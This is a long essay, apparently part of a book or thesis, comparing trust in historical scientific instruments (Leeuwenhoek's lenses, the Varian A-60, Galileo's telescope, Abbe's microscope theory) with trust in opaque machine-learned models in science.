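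Cocquyt, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron tomography of Van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes*, looked inside two of the surviving microscopes without taking them apart. The brass plates hide most of each lens, but neutrons can pass through the brass and still show the glass. The weaker microscope, which magnifies 118 times, has a lens that Leeuwenhoek ground and polished in the usual way. The lens of the stronger one, which magnifies 266 times, is a glass ball 1.3 millimetres across with a tiny stem. This matches a recipe that Hooke published in 1678, in which the maker melts the end of a thin glass thread until it forms a bead. An earlier researcher had proposed a special glass-blowing technique instead.

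Cocquyt and his colleagues conclude that Leeuwenhoek was secretive because he wanted to hide his debt to Hooke. A picture of a lens cannot confirm this guess about his motives, and the stronger microscope's history is documented only from the 1840s. Leeuwenhoek may also have been less secretive than people think. *Was Antoni van Leeuwenhoek secretive?* describes a repetition of his experiments with the eyes of bees and dragonflies that followed the account in his letters, most of which the Society never published.

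The evidence about the lens itself is better. In *'Van Leeuwenhoek concealed his indebtedness'*, an interview in the Delft university newspaper Delta, Cocquyt said that Leeuwenhoek had refined an existing technique and got the most out of it. The lens can still separate details 1.35 micrometres apart. Leeuwenhoek judged that a hundred of his smallest animals in a row would not reach the length of a grain of sand, and that 80 such grains made an inch. Dividing an inch (25,400 micrometres) by 80 and then by 100 gives about 3 micrometres, so a lens like this could have shown animals of that size.

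Secrecy did make Leeuwenhoek's findings harder to confirm. Lane writes that later microscopists could not match the clarity of his lenses, and for a long time many doubted or dismissed what he had seen. Hooke had found that single lenses strained his eyes, and most of his successors preferred microscopes with two lenses, which blurred fine detail. The Society's minutes still recorded that there was no doubt, but people who could no longer repeat the observation had less reason to agree.

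### How a theory becomes laboratory equipment

Most scientists who use closed instruments today could find out how they work, because the makers do not keep it secret, but have no need to. This situation arises through what sociologists call black-boxing, in which a delicate or disputed apparatus becomes a sealed device whose readings users accept without looking inside.

*Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) describes a laboratory in California where Latour spent about two years as an observer. The scientists there were trying to identify releasing factors, substances through which the brain controls hormones. Latour and Woolgar called much of the equipment "inscription devices" because it turned a sample into a curve or a set of figures that could go into a paper. Once the scientists had the curve, they discussed what it showed about the substance and stopped thinking about the weeks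 of work that had produced it.

Latour and Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* describes a chemist, called Albert, who used an NMR spectrometer to check whether his compounds were pure. He knew little more than the general principles of the physics, but that was enough to operate the controls. The machine was the product of some twenty years of research by physicists, who had argued about the theory in their own journals, settled it, and built it into the apparatus. Albert could use the result without repeating their arguments. Latour and Woolgar call such instruments "reified theory", meaning theory turned into a thing, a phrase they take from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard.

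The same laboratory also had procedures that nobody had managed to black-box. The instructions for one test, which measured a releasing factor with antibodies, ran to six pages. The result depended on the skill of particular technicians and on antibodies from particular goats at particular times of year. A scientist elsewhere could buy the same spectrometer but not that test. Makers can black-box an instrument only after they have found a way to make it work without relying on particular people and materials.

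Latour and Woolgar also explain why scientists so rarely challenge a sealed instrument. Someone could in principle dispute a result by disputing the theory of the mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, but Latour and Woolgar think changing that theory would be so hard that nobody will try. They add that the mass spectrometer is more powerful than a cheaper and simpler technique, but its results are no truer.

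*Laboratory Life*, by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, argues that a result from an accepted instrument is hard to dispute. That is right, but part of the difficulty comes from evidence that the instrument works. A critic of the mass spectrometer would have to explain why it gives the right masses for compounds that chemists already know by other means. The book's more radical claim, that the equipment constructs the substances it measures, is harder to accept. Nobody would have known about releasing factors without the laboratory's tests, but doctors later injected a synthetic version of one into patients and saw it act on their hormones, outside the laboratory where chemists had identified it.

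### The Varian A-60

Once a manufacturer had enclosed the workings of an NMR spectrometer, users no longer had to know as much about how it worked. Varian Associates, a company in Palo Alto, California, introduced the A-60 spectrometer in 1961. The company's engineers knew physics and electronics, while most of its customers were organic chemists who wanted to know where the hydrogen atoms were in a molecule.

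Hydrogen nuclei in the magnet of an A-60 absorb radio waves at about 60 million cycles per second. The electrons around a nucleus shield it slightly from the magnet, so the exact frequency depends on the atom's position in the molecule. In ordinary alcohol, the two groups of hydrogen atoms attached to carbon give signals about 2.5 parts per million apart, or about 150 cycles per second.

The frequency also rises and falls with the strength of the magnet. If the field drifts by one part per million while the spectrometer scans from one signal to the other, the second signal moves by 60 cycles and the measured gap is wrong by 40%. Chemists who used earlier spectrometers therefore had to watch for drift and keep adjusting the magnet. They also had to work out the scale of each chart by adding marker signals a known distance apart. Organic chemists either learned a good deal of physics or got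 help from a colleague who knew it.

The A-60 had a second sample, of water, permanently inside the magnet. If the field drifted, the water's signal began to shift, and a circuit corrected the drift. Because the scale stayed the same, Varian could print it on the chart paper. The chemist put a solution in a glass tube, added a reference compound to mark zero, lowered the tube into the machine and read the positions of the peaks off the chart.

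Users still had to recognise the instrument's artefacts, even though Varian had removed the need to understand its circuit. A jet of air spun the tube to even out small differences in the field, and the spinning could produce a small false peak on each side of a real one. With the tube turning 30 times a second, the false peaks appeared 30 cycles per second from the real peak, or half a part per million. A chemist who did not know this could report an impurity that was not there. The way to check was to change the spinning speed and see whether the small peaks moved.

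Nine years after the A-60 was introduced, *NMR Instrumentation since the Varian A-60* (Bible, 1970) reported that it had made NMR routine in many laboratories, but also noted a number of early difficulties with both the machine and the technique. John D. Roberts, an organic chemist at the California Institute of Technology and one of the first users, worked with Varian and helped other chemists learn to trust the instrument by teaching them what the spectra meant.

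The case could also be physically opened. Science History Institute's *Varian A-60 Proton NMR Console*, a museum record, describes a front panel that folds down to give access to the components. The institute's archive also holds *Varian Associates schematics*, circuit and magnet drawings from 1960 and 1961. When a machine gave strange results, a chemist who could not read such drawings could call someone able to read them.

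The philosopher Davis Baird thinks that instruments like these contain knowledge themselves, and do not merely apply knowledge written down elsewhere. In *Thing Knowledge* (2004) he begins with a small electric motor that Michael Faraday built in 1821, in which a wire turned around a magnet. Faraday sent ready-made copies to other scientists. They disagreed about why the wire turned, but anyone with a copy could make it turn without Faraday's skill or his theory. Baird says such a device carries working knowledge. Measuring instruments combine this knowledge with theory that their designers built in, so somebody like Albert can benefit from both.

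Baird is right that a device can pass on an ability its new owner cannot put into words, even if, as critics may reply, only people can know things. Learned models do this too, since a user can download one and classify galaxies without knowing how it works. But engineers understood the theory built into an A-60 and designed a circuit around it. Nobody designed the corresponding part of a learned model, so its user cannot assume that anyone has ever been able to explain it.

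### When the right answer is in dispute

Varian could sell a closed spectrometer because chemists already agreed on what it should show for alcohol. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case where scientists had no such agreement. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. His detectors were aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne. A passing wave should make a bar ring very faintly, and sensors on its surface turned the vibration into an electrical signal. Many other things could make a bar ring, so Weber looked for times when a bar in Maryland and another about 1,000 kilometres away, near Chicago, rang at once.

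Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber's supporters could say that those detectors were not good enough or differed from his in some way that mattered. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that the problem is circular and called it the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. A good detector registers the waves if they are there and nothing if they are not, so physicists need to know whether the waves are there to know whether their detector is good.

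Collins had also studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser. Nobody he met had managed it from published descriptions alone, but everyone knew when they had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Weber's critics had no comparable test of whether a detector worked. Collins concluded that experiments by themselves could not have ended the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by judging the reputations of those involved and by following a few forceful critics. By about 1975 nearly all of them thought Weber was wrong.

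Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had broken the circle by calibrating their detectors. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), he pointed out that they had applied electrical pulses of known strength to their bars and checked that the detectors registered them. They could do this whether or not gravitational waves existed. Their method of analysing the signal also picked out these pulses better than Weber's did, as Weber admitted.

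Weber argued that a gravitational wave might not look like a short electrical pulse, so a method that was worse at finding the pulses might be better at finding the waves. Collins similarly argued that calibration in general uses a substitute for the real signal, so somebody has to assume that the detector responds to both in the same way. Several critics answered Weber by reanalysing their own data with his method, and they still found nothing.

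Franklin's best evidence is independent of the pulses. Weber reported that one of his detectors had rung at the same moments as another group's detector in Rochester, New York. But the two groups had labelled their recordings in different time zones, so Weber had been comparing signals more than four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have produced those matches, so Weber's procedure could find false matches, whatever the right answer about gravitational waves was.

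This is the same kind of test as Robert Wood's secret removal of the prism in Nancy. It avoids the regress because it checks what the instrument and its operator report when the effect cannot be present, which doesn't require agreement on whether the effect exists. Franklin therefore better explains why physicists were right to reject Weber's claim, although Collins may well be right that reputations affected how quickly they rejected it. Physicists first detected gravitational waves directly in 2015, with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's bars.

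Scientists can make both checks on a learned model, either planting a known signal in real data to see whether the model detects it or giving the model data in which the signal cannot be present. The first check is weaker for a model than it was for an aluminium bar. Physicists could calculate how a bar would respond to a force of almost any shape, so they knew how much the difference between a pulse and a wave should matter. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether a model will respond the same way to a planted signal and a slightly different real one. The second check needs no such calculation, so it is especially useful for models.

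### Who can open the box

Suppose a chemist finds a peak on an A-60 chart that makes no sense. Varian's engineer can test each circuit, find the component that has failed, and explain why that failure produces the peak. The maker of a learned model can read every weight and knows how the training went, but usually cannot say what the model has learned to respond to, or which weights to change when it goes wrong.

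Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives the example of a small, colourful printed sticker. Tom Brown and his colleagues designed it to make image-recognition models label any photograph it appears in as a toaster. Developers can train later models to resist such stickers, but at the time nobody fully understood why the sticker worked. Its designers had a plausible idea, that the models respond to the most striking object in a picture and the sticker is more striking than any real object, but an engineer who repairs spectrometers needs a firmer understanding of the instrument than that.

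Koskinen thinks this undermines the way scientists normally depend on each other. Modern research is too large and specialised for anyone to check everything, so scientists have to accept work they could not check even if they had the time. Many philosophers think this requires trust and not just reliance. Unlike a rope that breaks under a climber who relied on it, a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, because she was responsible for telling the truth. Scientific communities support this trust with training, peer review and records that others can inspect.

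On this view, relying on an instrument means trusting people, so a chemist may use a spectrometer without understanding it if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that learned models fail this condition because no one understands them well enough to take that responsibility. Scientists then depend on a model as blindly as they sometimes depend on a colleague, but a model cannot be honest, careless or accountable.

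Koskinen considers several solutions. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if it consistently gives reliable results, which they can establish with tests, a record of past successes and expert judgement. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility entirely. Others treat a scientist and her instrument as a single thinker. One version of this view requires that the scientist be able to notice when the instrument goes wrong. She would notice if a model labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake.

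Andy Clark drops that requirement, since people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that "I remember it" does not count as a justification in science. A historian who remembers a document has to produce it. A scientist must be able to support a claim with something that other people can examine, however she arrived at it. If the claim rests only on a model's output, she may have nothing else to show them. Koskinen makes an exception for models that only suggest ideas. If a model proposes a new drug and chemists then make and test it, the tests justify the claim.

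She identifies a real loss, but she sets a standard that scientists have not always met. She says that someone in the community has always understood the instrument, but this was not true of the telescope in 1610. Mark Welser believed in Jupiter's moons because he trusted Clavius, who could not explain how the telescope worked. Clavius could still answer for what he and his colleagues had seen, on which nights, and with which telescopes. Hooke vouched for the little animals in much the same way. People can therefore take responsibility for checks on an instrument without a theory of how it works.

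The developer of a learned model can also answer for the examples, the test and the failures found so far. This is enough to support claims about cases like the tested ones, but Varian's engineer could also say what would happen to a sample that nobody had tried.

The user often gets less than the developer could provide. Žliobaitė writes that scientists who adopt a learned model often trust it because of the reputation of the institution behind it, other people's use of it, or its published scores. Large collaborations also divide the work among many people, but each of them can in principle defend what they signed. With a learned model, the people who collected the examples or chose the training method may have made the decisions that shaped a result, and they may never have heard of the study that uses the model. Žliobaitė worries that a confidence score then replaces the scientist's own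 judgement. The scientist is still responsible for the claim, but it is harder to tell who decided that the evidence was good enough.

Roberts was in a much better position with the A-60 because he could tell its builders what chemists needed and tell chemists what the machine did badly. A few scientists play a similar role for learned models, and a laboratory that trains its own model has makers and users working together. Both arrangements narrow the gap between the two groups, even if neither group can explain the model.

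### A model withdrawn from its users

Žliobaitė also points out that two systems with the same name may differ in their training data or updates. If a second team gets a different result, the first result may be wrong, or the second team may have used what was in effect a different instrument. The problem is worse when scientists use a model over the internet that runs on a company's computers, because the company can change or remove the model at any time.

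On 31 March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, released *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Volunteers held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the volunteers picked it as the human 73% of the time.

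Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the service that lets researchers and developers run its models from their own programs. It did so on 14 July, and recommended a newer model that was cheaper to run. Some subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in the ChatGPT app for a time, but the app adds its own instructions, so the set-up was not the same. A team that doubted the 73% could repeat the experiment with another model, but a different score would not show whether the original score was right.

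Jones and Bergen also tested Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. Volunteers took it for the human 56% of the time when it was given the same instructions. Anyone with enough computing power can still run that model and check the figure, even though they may understand its weights no better than those of GPT-4.5. Scientists can also examine the published weights later with new methods, as they can an old microscope. Cocquyt and his colleagues could study Leeuwenhoek's lens three centuries later because a museum still had it, and they used a method that did not exist in his time.

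## What a theory of the instrument adds, and what a learned model lacks

The telescope is the main precedent for trusting an instrument that nobody could explain, but some historians doubt that it was unexplained. Yaakov Zik and Giora Hon think Galileo had worked out a theory of the telescope and kept it secret. If they are right, Galileo knew why his instrument worked, so he is a poor precedent for scientists who do not know why theirs work.

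### Did Galileo have a theory?

Most historians think Galileo improved the telescope by trial and error, using what spectacle makers already knew about lenses. The historian Sven Dupré argued in 2005 that Galileo tried several convex lenses at the front of the tube with an ordinary concave lens, which spreads light out, at the eye. He quickly found that front lenses with longer focal lengths magnified more. A convex lens's focal length is the distance at which it brings light from a far-off object to a point. In *Mathematical instruments and the Theory of the concave spherical mirror*, Dupré also warns against separating art from science too sharply in Galileo's early optics.

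Zik and Hon (2017), in *History of science and science combined*, test the trial-and-error account against a description by Antonio Priuli, a Venetian who tried Galileo's telescope on the tower of St Mark's on 21 August 1609. Priuli wrote that the tube was about 60 centimetres long and that the telescope magnified nine times, which is enough information to calculate the focal lengths of the lenses.

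The telescope's magnification is the focal length of the front lens, or objective, divided by that of the eyepiece. Its length is the first focal length minus the second. If the magnification is 9, the objective's focal length is nine times the eyepiece's, so the tube is eight times as long as the eyepiece's focal length. A 600-millimetre tube therefore needs an eyepiece with a focal length of 75 millimetres and an objective with one of 675. Zik and Hon used lens-design software and got 73 and 663, which give a magnification of 9.1 in a tube of 590 millimetres.

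An objective with a focal length of 663 millimetres was a common weak spectacle lens that anyone could buy. The eyepiece was more unusual. By Zik and Hon's figures, the strongest standard concave lenses had a focal length of about 200 millimetres, and a nine-power telescope using one would have been 1.6 metres long. Even if Priuli misjudged the telescope's length by 10 centimetres either way, the eyepiece's focal length must have been between about 61 and 83 millimetres.

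A surviving telescope of Galileo's fits the same two rules. Museo Galileo's *Galileo's telescope* gives its focal lengths as 1,330 and 94 millimetres. Dividing them gives a magnification of 14.1, and subtracting them gives a length of 1,236 millimetres. The museum lists the magnification as 14 and the overall length as 1,273 millimetres.

The spectacle makers thought the objective magnified the image and the eyepiece only sharpened it. Galileo strengthened the eyepiece, so Zik and Hon conclude that he must have realised the two lenses worked as a system.

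If Priuli's description is roughly right, the calculation shows that Galileo used a strong eyepiece. It is less clear that he needed a theory to choose one. In *Galileo’s Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope*, Zik and Hon take the alternative to calculation to be that he kept trying stronger eyepieces in the hope that one would eventually work, and they doubt he would have had the confidence. But he would have seen an improvement at every step, which someone with a handful of concave lenses could notice in an afternoon. With a 663-millimetre objective, an eyepiece of 200 millimetres magnifies 3.3 times, one of 150 magnifies 4.4 times, and one of 100 magnifies 6.6 times.

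Strong concave lenses may also have been easier to get than Zik and Hon suppose. Van Helden writes, in his chapter in van Helden and colleagues, that they were available, and that an objective with a focal length of 80 centimetres and an eyepiece of 10 would have magnified eight times. Harriot had a six-power telescope in early August 1609, before Galileo's demonstration in Venice. Van Helden suggests that its lenses had focal lengths of perhaps 60 and 10 centimetres and might just have come from a spectacle maker's shop.

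The surviving fourteen-power telescope also gives little support to Zik and Hon's account. Its objective has twice the focal length of the one they calculate for Venice, and its eyepiece is slightly weaker. If Galileo went from that telescope to this one, he took the step Dupré describes. The concave side of the eyepiece has a radius of 48.5 millimetres, so it would fit a ball 97 millimetres across. Galileo's shopping list from the winter of 1609 includes artillery balls, which he needed for grinding concave lenses and which van Helden guesses were about 10 centimetres across. The size of these balls may have influenced the eyepiece's strength more than any theory did.

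Zik and Hon also ask why other talented people failed to improve the telescope if craft experience was enough. They probably failed because good objectives were very hard to make, and Galileo ground dozens to get a few. He never published a theory of the telescope, and in 1614 he said Kepler's book on lenses was so difficult that even Kepler did not understand it. Zik and Hon themselves call their earlier reconstruction of Galileo's reasoning "speculative history".

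Galileo probably knew that both lenses affected the magnification, and he may have known the exact rule. But he could have found that rule by measuring, and he could not have used it to explain why stars had coloured fringes or to predict when a telescope would show one star as two. Even if he had a full theory, the merchant and the Jesuits who confirmed Jupiter's moons in 1610 did not. They still had good grounds for believing in the moons, so the history supports the instrument analogy whether or not Galileo had a theory.

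### What Kepler worked out

Kepler's theory of 1611 shows how much could be done with an approximate law of refraction. He assumed that when light enters glass at less than 30 degrees from the perpendicular, the angle inside the glass is two thirds of the angle outside. At 30 degrees this gives 20 degrees, while the exact law gives about 19.5. From this approximation Kepler proved that a lens with two equally curved convex faces focuses light from a distant object at a distance equal to the radius of the faces.

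Kepler then explained the kind of telescope Galileo used. It magnifies more with a stronger eyepiece or a weaker objective. His readers could therefore learn from a proof what Galileo had either calculated or found by trying lenses. Kepler also showed that the eyepiece had to sit between the objective and the point where the objective focused the light. But he had no rule for the exact distance between the lenses, so a maker still had to slide the tube in and out until the image was sharp.

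Kepler's most original result was that two convex lenses could give a sharp, enlarged, upside-down view. Museo Galileo's *Conceiving New Telescopes* presents this as a design for a new telescope that nobody built at the time. Malet, in a chapter in van Helden and colleagues, doubts that Kepler meant it as a telescope, because Kepler gave it a single proposition and left it out of the part of his book that covers telescopes. Either way, Kepler had worked out on paper what a combination of lenses would do.

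The new design came into wide use only in the 1630s, mainly through the Neapolitan optician Francesco Fontana, according to Museo Galileo's *The Keplerian telescope*. By the middle of the century it had replaced Galileo's. Its wider, evenly bright field of view improved on that of Galileo's fourteen-power telescope, which showed a patch of sky only half as wide as the full Moon. Museo Galileo adds that the observer could put a micrometer, a device for measuring small angles, inside the tube where the image forms. Kepler could not have predicted this use from his theory, because he did not treat the lens as forming an image at a definite place inside the telescope.

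The first theory of the telescope therefore changed practice slowly. Malet notes that most improvements to seventeenth-century optical instruments came from practice and experiment. Telescope makers did use Kepler's book, though, and extended his reasoning to new combinations of up to five lenses.

### Abbe's limit

The microscope is a better example of what a mature theory can do. In the 1860s Carl Zeiss, who made microscopes in Jena, asked the physicist Ernst Abbe to help him design lenses by calculation. Zeiss's workers had been combining lenses by trial until they got a good image. Abbe's theory was still incomplete when he designed his first lenses. He narrowed the cone of light that entered them, which should have reduced blur, but they showed less fine detail than the lenses made by trial.

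Abbe published his explanation in 1873. Fine detail in a specimen, such as a row of closely spaced lines, sends some of the light to the sides, and the finer the lines, the wider the angle. The lens has to collect at least two of the resulting beams to form an image of the lines. If it catches only the beam that goes straight through, as the narrow lenses had, the observer sees an evenly lit field with no lines.

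This sets a limit on the smallest spacing, *d*, that a microscope can show:

*d* = λ / (2NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. It is the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the material between lens and specimen bends light. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a very good lens used with oil has a numerical aperture of 1.4. Dividing 550 by twice 1.4 gives about 196 nanometres. The microscope can show the outline of a bacterium 1,000 nanometres long, but not the structure of a virus 100 nanometres across.

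Testing alone could not have established this. A maker who had tried hundreds of lenses might have noticed that the best ones all showed about the same level of detail, but would not have known whether better glass would help. A biologist who knows the theory can tell that regular lines 50 nanometres apart, seen through an ordinary light microscope, are an artefact, even if every other light microscope in the building shows them too.

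Abbe could also produce artefacts on purpose. He shone light through a grating of fine lines, which split it into several beams, and blocked every other beam inside the microscope. The image then showed twice as many lines as the grating had, as his theory implied.

The formula also implied that a shorter wavelength would reveal finer detail. Ernst Ruska, who built the first electron microscope with Max Knoll in Berlin, recalled in his Nobel lecture that he was dismayed to learn that electrons also behave as waves. He then calculated that their wavelength was about 100,000 times shorter than that of light. In 1932 he and Knoll used Abbe's reasoning to estimate that their kind of microscope could reach about 0.2 nanometres. Nobody had tested an instrument anywhere near that limit, and it took about forty years before one reached it.

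Methods for getting past Abbe's limit also came from understanding it. The limit assumes that neighbouring points in the specimen shine at the same time. In the 1990s Stefan Hell worked out how to keep most of these points dark while a small spot glowed. Microscopes using this method can separate points a few tens of nanometres apart with visible light. Hell shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

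### Correcting a reading, and two ways to calibrate

A theory of the instrument also lets users correct readings they know are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a measuring rod that expands as it warms. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius. If someone marks a one-metre steel rule at 20°C and uses it at 30°C, its marks are too far apart, and an object exactly a metre long appears 0.12 millimetres too short. The user can add 0.12 millimetres to the reading without having tested the rule at 30°C.

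In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013), the philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the position of a pointer, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and its surroundings, so the same pointer position can support different claims depending on how the user models the measurement.

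Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, treats calibration as building and testing such models, which can be more or less detailed. In black-box calibration, the user treats the instrument as a single unit. To calibrate a caliper this way, a technician measures metal blocks of known length, writes down the readings, and uses them to convert later readings into lengths. In white-box calibration, the user models each part of the instrument and each outside influence, estimates the error from each, and combines the estimates.

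White-box calibration becomes necessary when there is nothing better to compare an instrument with. The best caesium clocks define the second, so there is no more accurate clock of the same kind to check them against. The definition refers to caesium atoms at absolute zero, which no clock can reach. Heat radiation from a room-temperature apparatus lowers the atoms' frequency by about 17 parts in a million billion, which slows the clock by half a microsecond a year. Physicists calculate this shift from theory and correct for it, along with others from magnetic fields and gravity.

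Testing a learned model on held-out data is a form of black-box calibration. This is an acceptable method; calipers are calibrated the same way, and Galileo's telescope was tested that way on ships. But a technician who calibrates a caliper at 10, 20 and 30 millimetres will also trust it at 25, because the jaws slide along the same bar in the same way at every length. Users of learned models need a similar reason to trust a model on cases between and beyond the tested ones.

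### Why a few tests went further with a lens

Early telescopes worked without being designed from a theory, so building a learned model without one is not new. A more important difference between the two is that a telescope's behavior can vary very little from one case to the next. Its two focal lengths fix its magnification, and the shapes of the lenses and the kind of glass fix most of its other behavior. The glass bends light by the same law whether the light comes from a church or a planet.

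A learned model's weights are also fixed after training, but the same arithmetic can amount to very different rules for different inputs. Suppose a correct model should triple its input *x*, and a faulty one triples it and then adds 5 × sin(180° × *x*). The extra term is zero for every whole number, so the faulty model passes every test that uses whole numbers. For an input of 2.5, however, it gives 12.5 instead of 7.5. A function with millions of weights can contain many such terms, and retrained copies of the same model can differ in this way even when their test scores match.

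Observers in 1610 did not know the law of refraction, but they did not need it to discover that the telescope was consistent. They could vary an object's brightness, colour, distance and position in the field of view, and there were not many more things to vary. Horky's double stars came from one of these, since a star is a bright point on a dark background. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image-recognition models, contains 150,528 numbers, and no one can vary each of them, let alone all their combinations.

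Learned models are usually much better behaved than the invented one. Training tends to produce functions that change fairly smoothly, and real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. A good score on a large test set is evidence that the model's output doesn't swing wildly among ordinary cases, but it is much weaker evidence about cases outside the range of the training data, where a telescope's fixed law was most useful.

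### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in a 2025 paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The team used FourCastNet, a learned model that predicts the global atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its current state. Forecasters can feed each prediction back into the model to forecast several days ahead.

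The researchers trained several versions on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every case with a Category 3, 4 or 5 tropical cyclone, which left no cyclones with sustained winds above about 178 kilometres per hour. They then tested both versions on forecasting Category 5 cyclones, which have winds of at least 252 kilometres per hour, from 2018 to 2023.

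The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual overall score would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. It predicted that a storm was coming but underestimated its strength, typically forecasting one no stronger than those in its training data.

Air obeys the same physical laws in a weak cyclone and a strong one. A traditional forecasting program calculates with those laws, so it can simulate a Category 5 storm without having a record of one. Such programs still make errors, because they divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to show the centre of a cyclone properly and use fitted approximations for clouds. But their developers can say which approximation is likely to fail, and in which direction.

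FourCastNet did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions of the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill. They had evidently applied what they learned from strong storms elsewhere, although the model could not extrapolate to storms stronger than any in its training data. The transfer between regions surprised the researchers, because the model's input indirectly indicates location, so it could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

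By 2025, newer learned weather models had surpassed FourCastNet, but they showed a similar weakness. In a paper that year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the main physics-based program of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models often did better on ordinary weather, but the physics-based program was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, where the learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

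Pangu-Weather, however, seems to have learned some relationships that hold well outside its training data. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave the model artificial situations unlike any real day, such as an averaged atmosphere with a steady source of heat added over the tropics. It produced much the same pattern of winds and waves as a long-standing meteorological theory predicts. It also developed storms realistically from small disturbances. A model that had only memorised past weather should have failed these tests, but nobody could have known in advance which ones Pangu-Weather would pass.

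### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a known law inside a model. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, including for systems it had not seen.

All those orbits follow from Newton's law of gravitation. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and his colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned this law should be able to use it for a closely related task. They trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions.

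The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law. One involved the sine of the reciprocal of another sine. The search also produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, as if gravity changed from place to place. The researchers concluded that the network had learned many rules of thumb for particular groups of cases rather than a single law.

This result concerns the theory of the subject, planetary motion, but it also bears on the theory of the instrument. If the network had been calculating with Newton's law, anyone who found that out would have known when to trust it, including for a spacecraft or a star with ten planets. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred what the network had learned from how it handled a second task. The network might contain the law in some form that the extra training did not bring out. This makes little practical difference, since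 a law that nobody can get the model to use does not help anyone predict when the model will fail.

The failure depends on the model's design. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a different kind of network on about thirty years of real positions of the Sun, planets and moons. From what it had learned, they recovered Newton's formula for gravity and good estimates of the bodies' masses. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's laws of motion, so it had only a small part of the theory left to find.

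In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues returned to transformers and used much weaker assumptions. When they had the network predict positions as continuous quantities and trained it on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on a long stretch of the curve and learned something close to Newton's forces. Its predictions were accurate either way. The researchers could tell the two solutions apart because they already knew both theories. Scientists who use a learned model on a problem without a known law cannot make that comparison.

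### Theory that comes in with the data

Some philosophers object to the idea that learned models lack theory, because people use theory to choose the examples and the correct answers. Termine and colleagues accept this but distinguish several ways theory can be involved.

Termine and his colleagues compare learned models with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its equations have no term for recovered people becoming susceptible again, because the modellers assume, from immunology, that infection leaves people immune. Nobody could write the equations without some assumption like this. But an engineer can use the same method of adjusting weights to predict cancer risk or financial risk, and the same type of network to tell cats from dogs or harmless moles from melanomas. Termine and his colleagues call the choice of method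 and network type "theory-indifferent", meaning that the engineer may use theory to make it but does not have to.

Biologists organise their databases with categories that come from biological theory, so a model trained on the data learns those categories even though nobody builds them into its design. Termine and his colleagues call this "theory-infection".

They also describe how less theory now goes into preparing the data. Researchers trying to detect psychiatric disorders from brain scans used to choose the features themselves, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, because neuroscience suggested they mattered. Newer networks construct their own features from the raw image, and these may not match anything neuroscientists have named.

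This account seems right, but theory that enters through the data does not replace a theory of the instrument. The European Centre produced FourCastNet's training records by running a physics-based weather program and correcting it with measurements, so physical theory shaped every number the model learned from. Still, the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast one. It had no way to apply the theory to a storm stronger than those in its training data.

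### Explaining a model after training it

Kepler explained the telescope after people had started using it, and somebody might do the same for a learned model. Termine and his colleagues say that scientists already need theory to make sense of a finished model if they want to use it for more than prediction. They call this role of theory "theory-aid". Since 2025, researchers have been looking inside scientific models in much more detail.

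A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the numbers that pass through the first. It approximates each set of numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents from the inputs on which it is most active. Elana Simon and James Zou applied this method to ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, in *InterPLM* (2025). They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, but no more than 46 clear matches in a layer among ESM-2's individual units.

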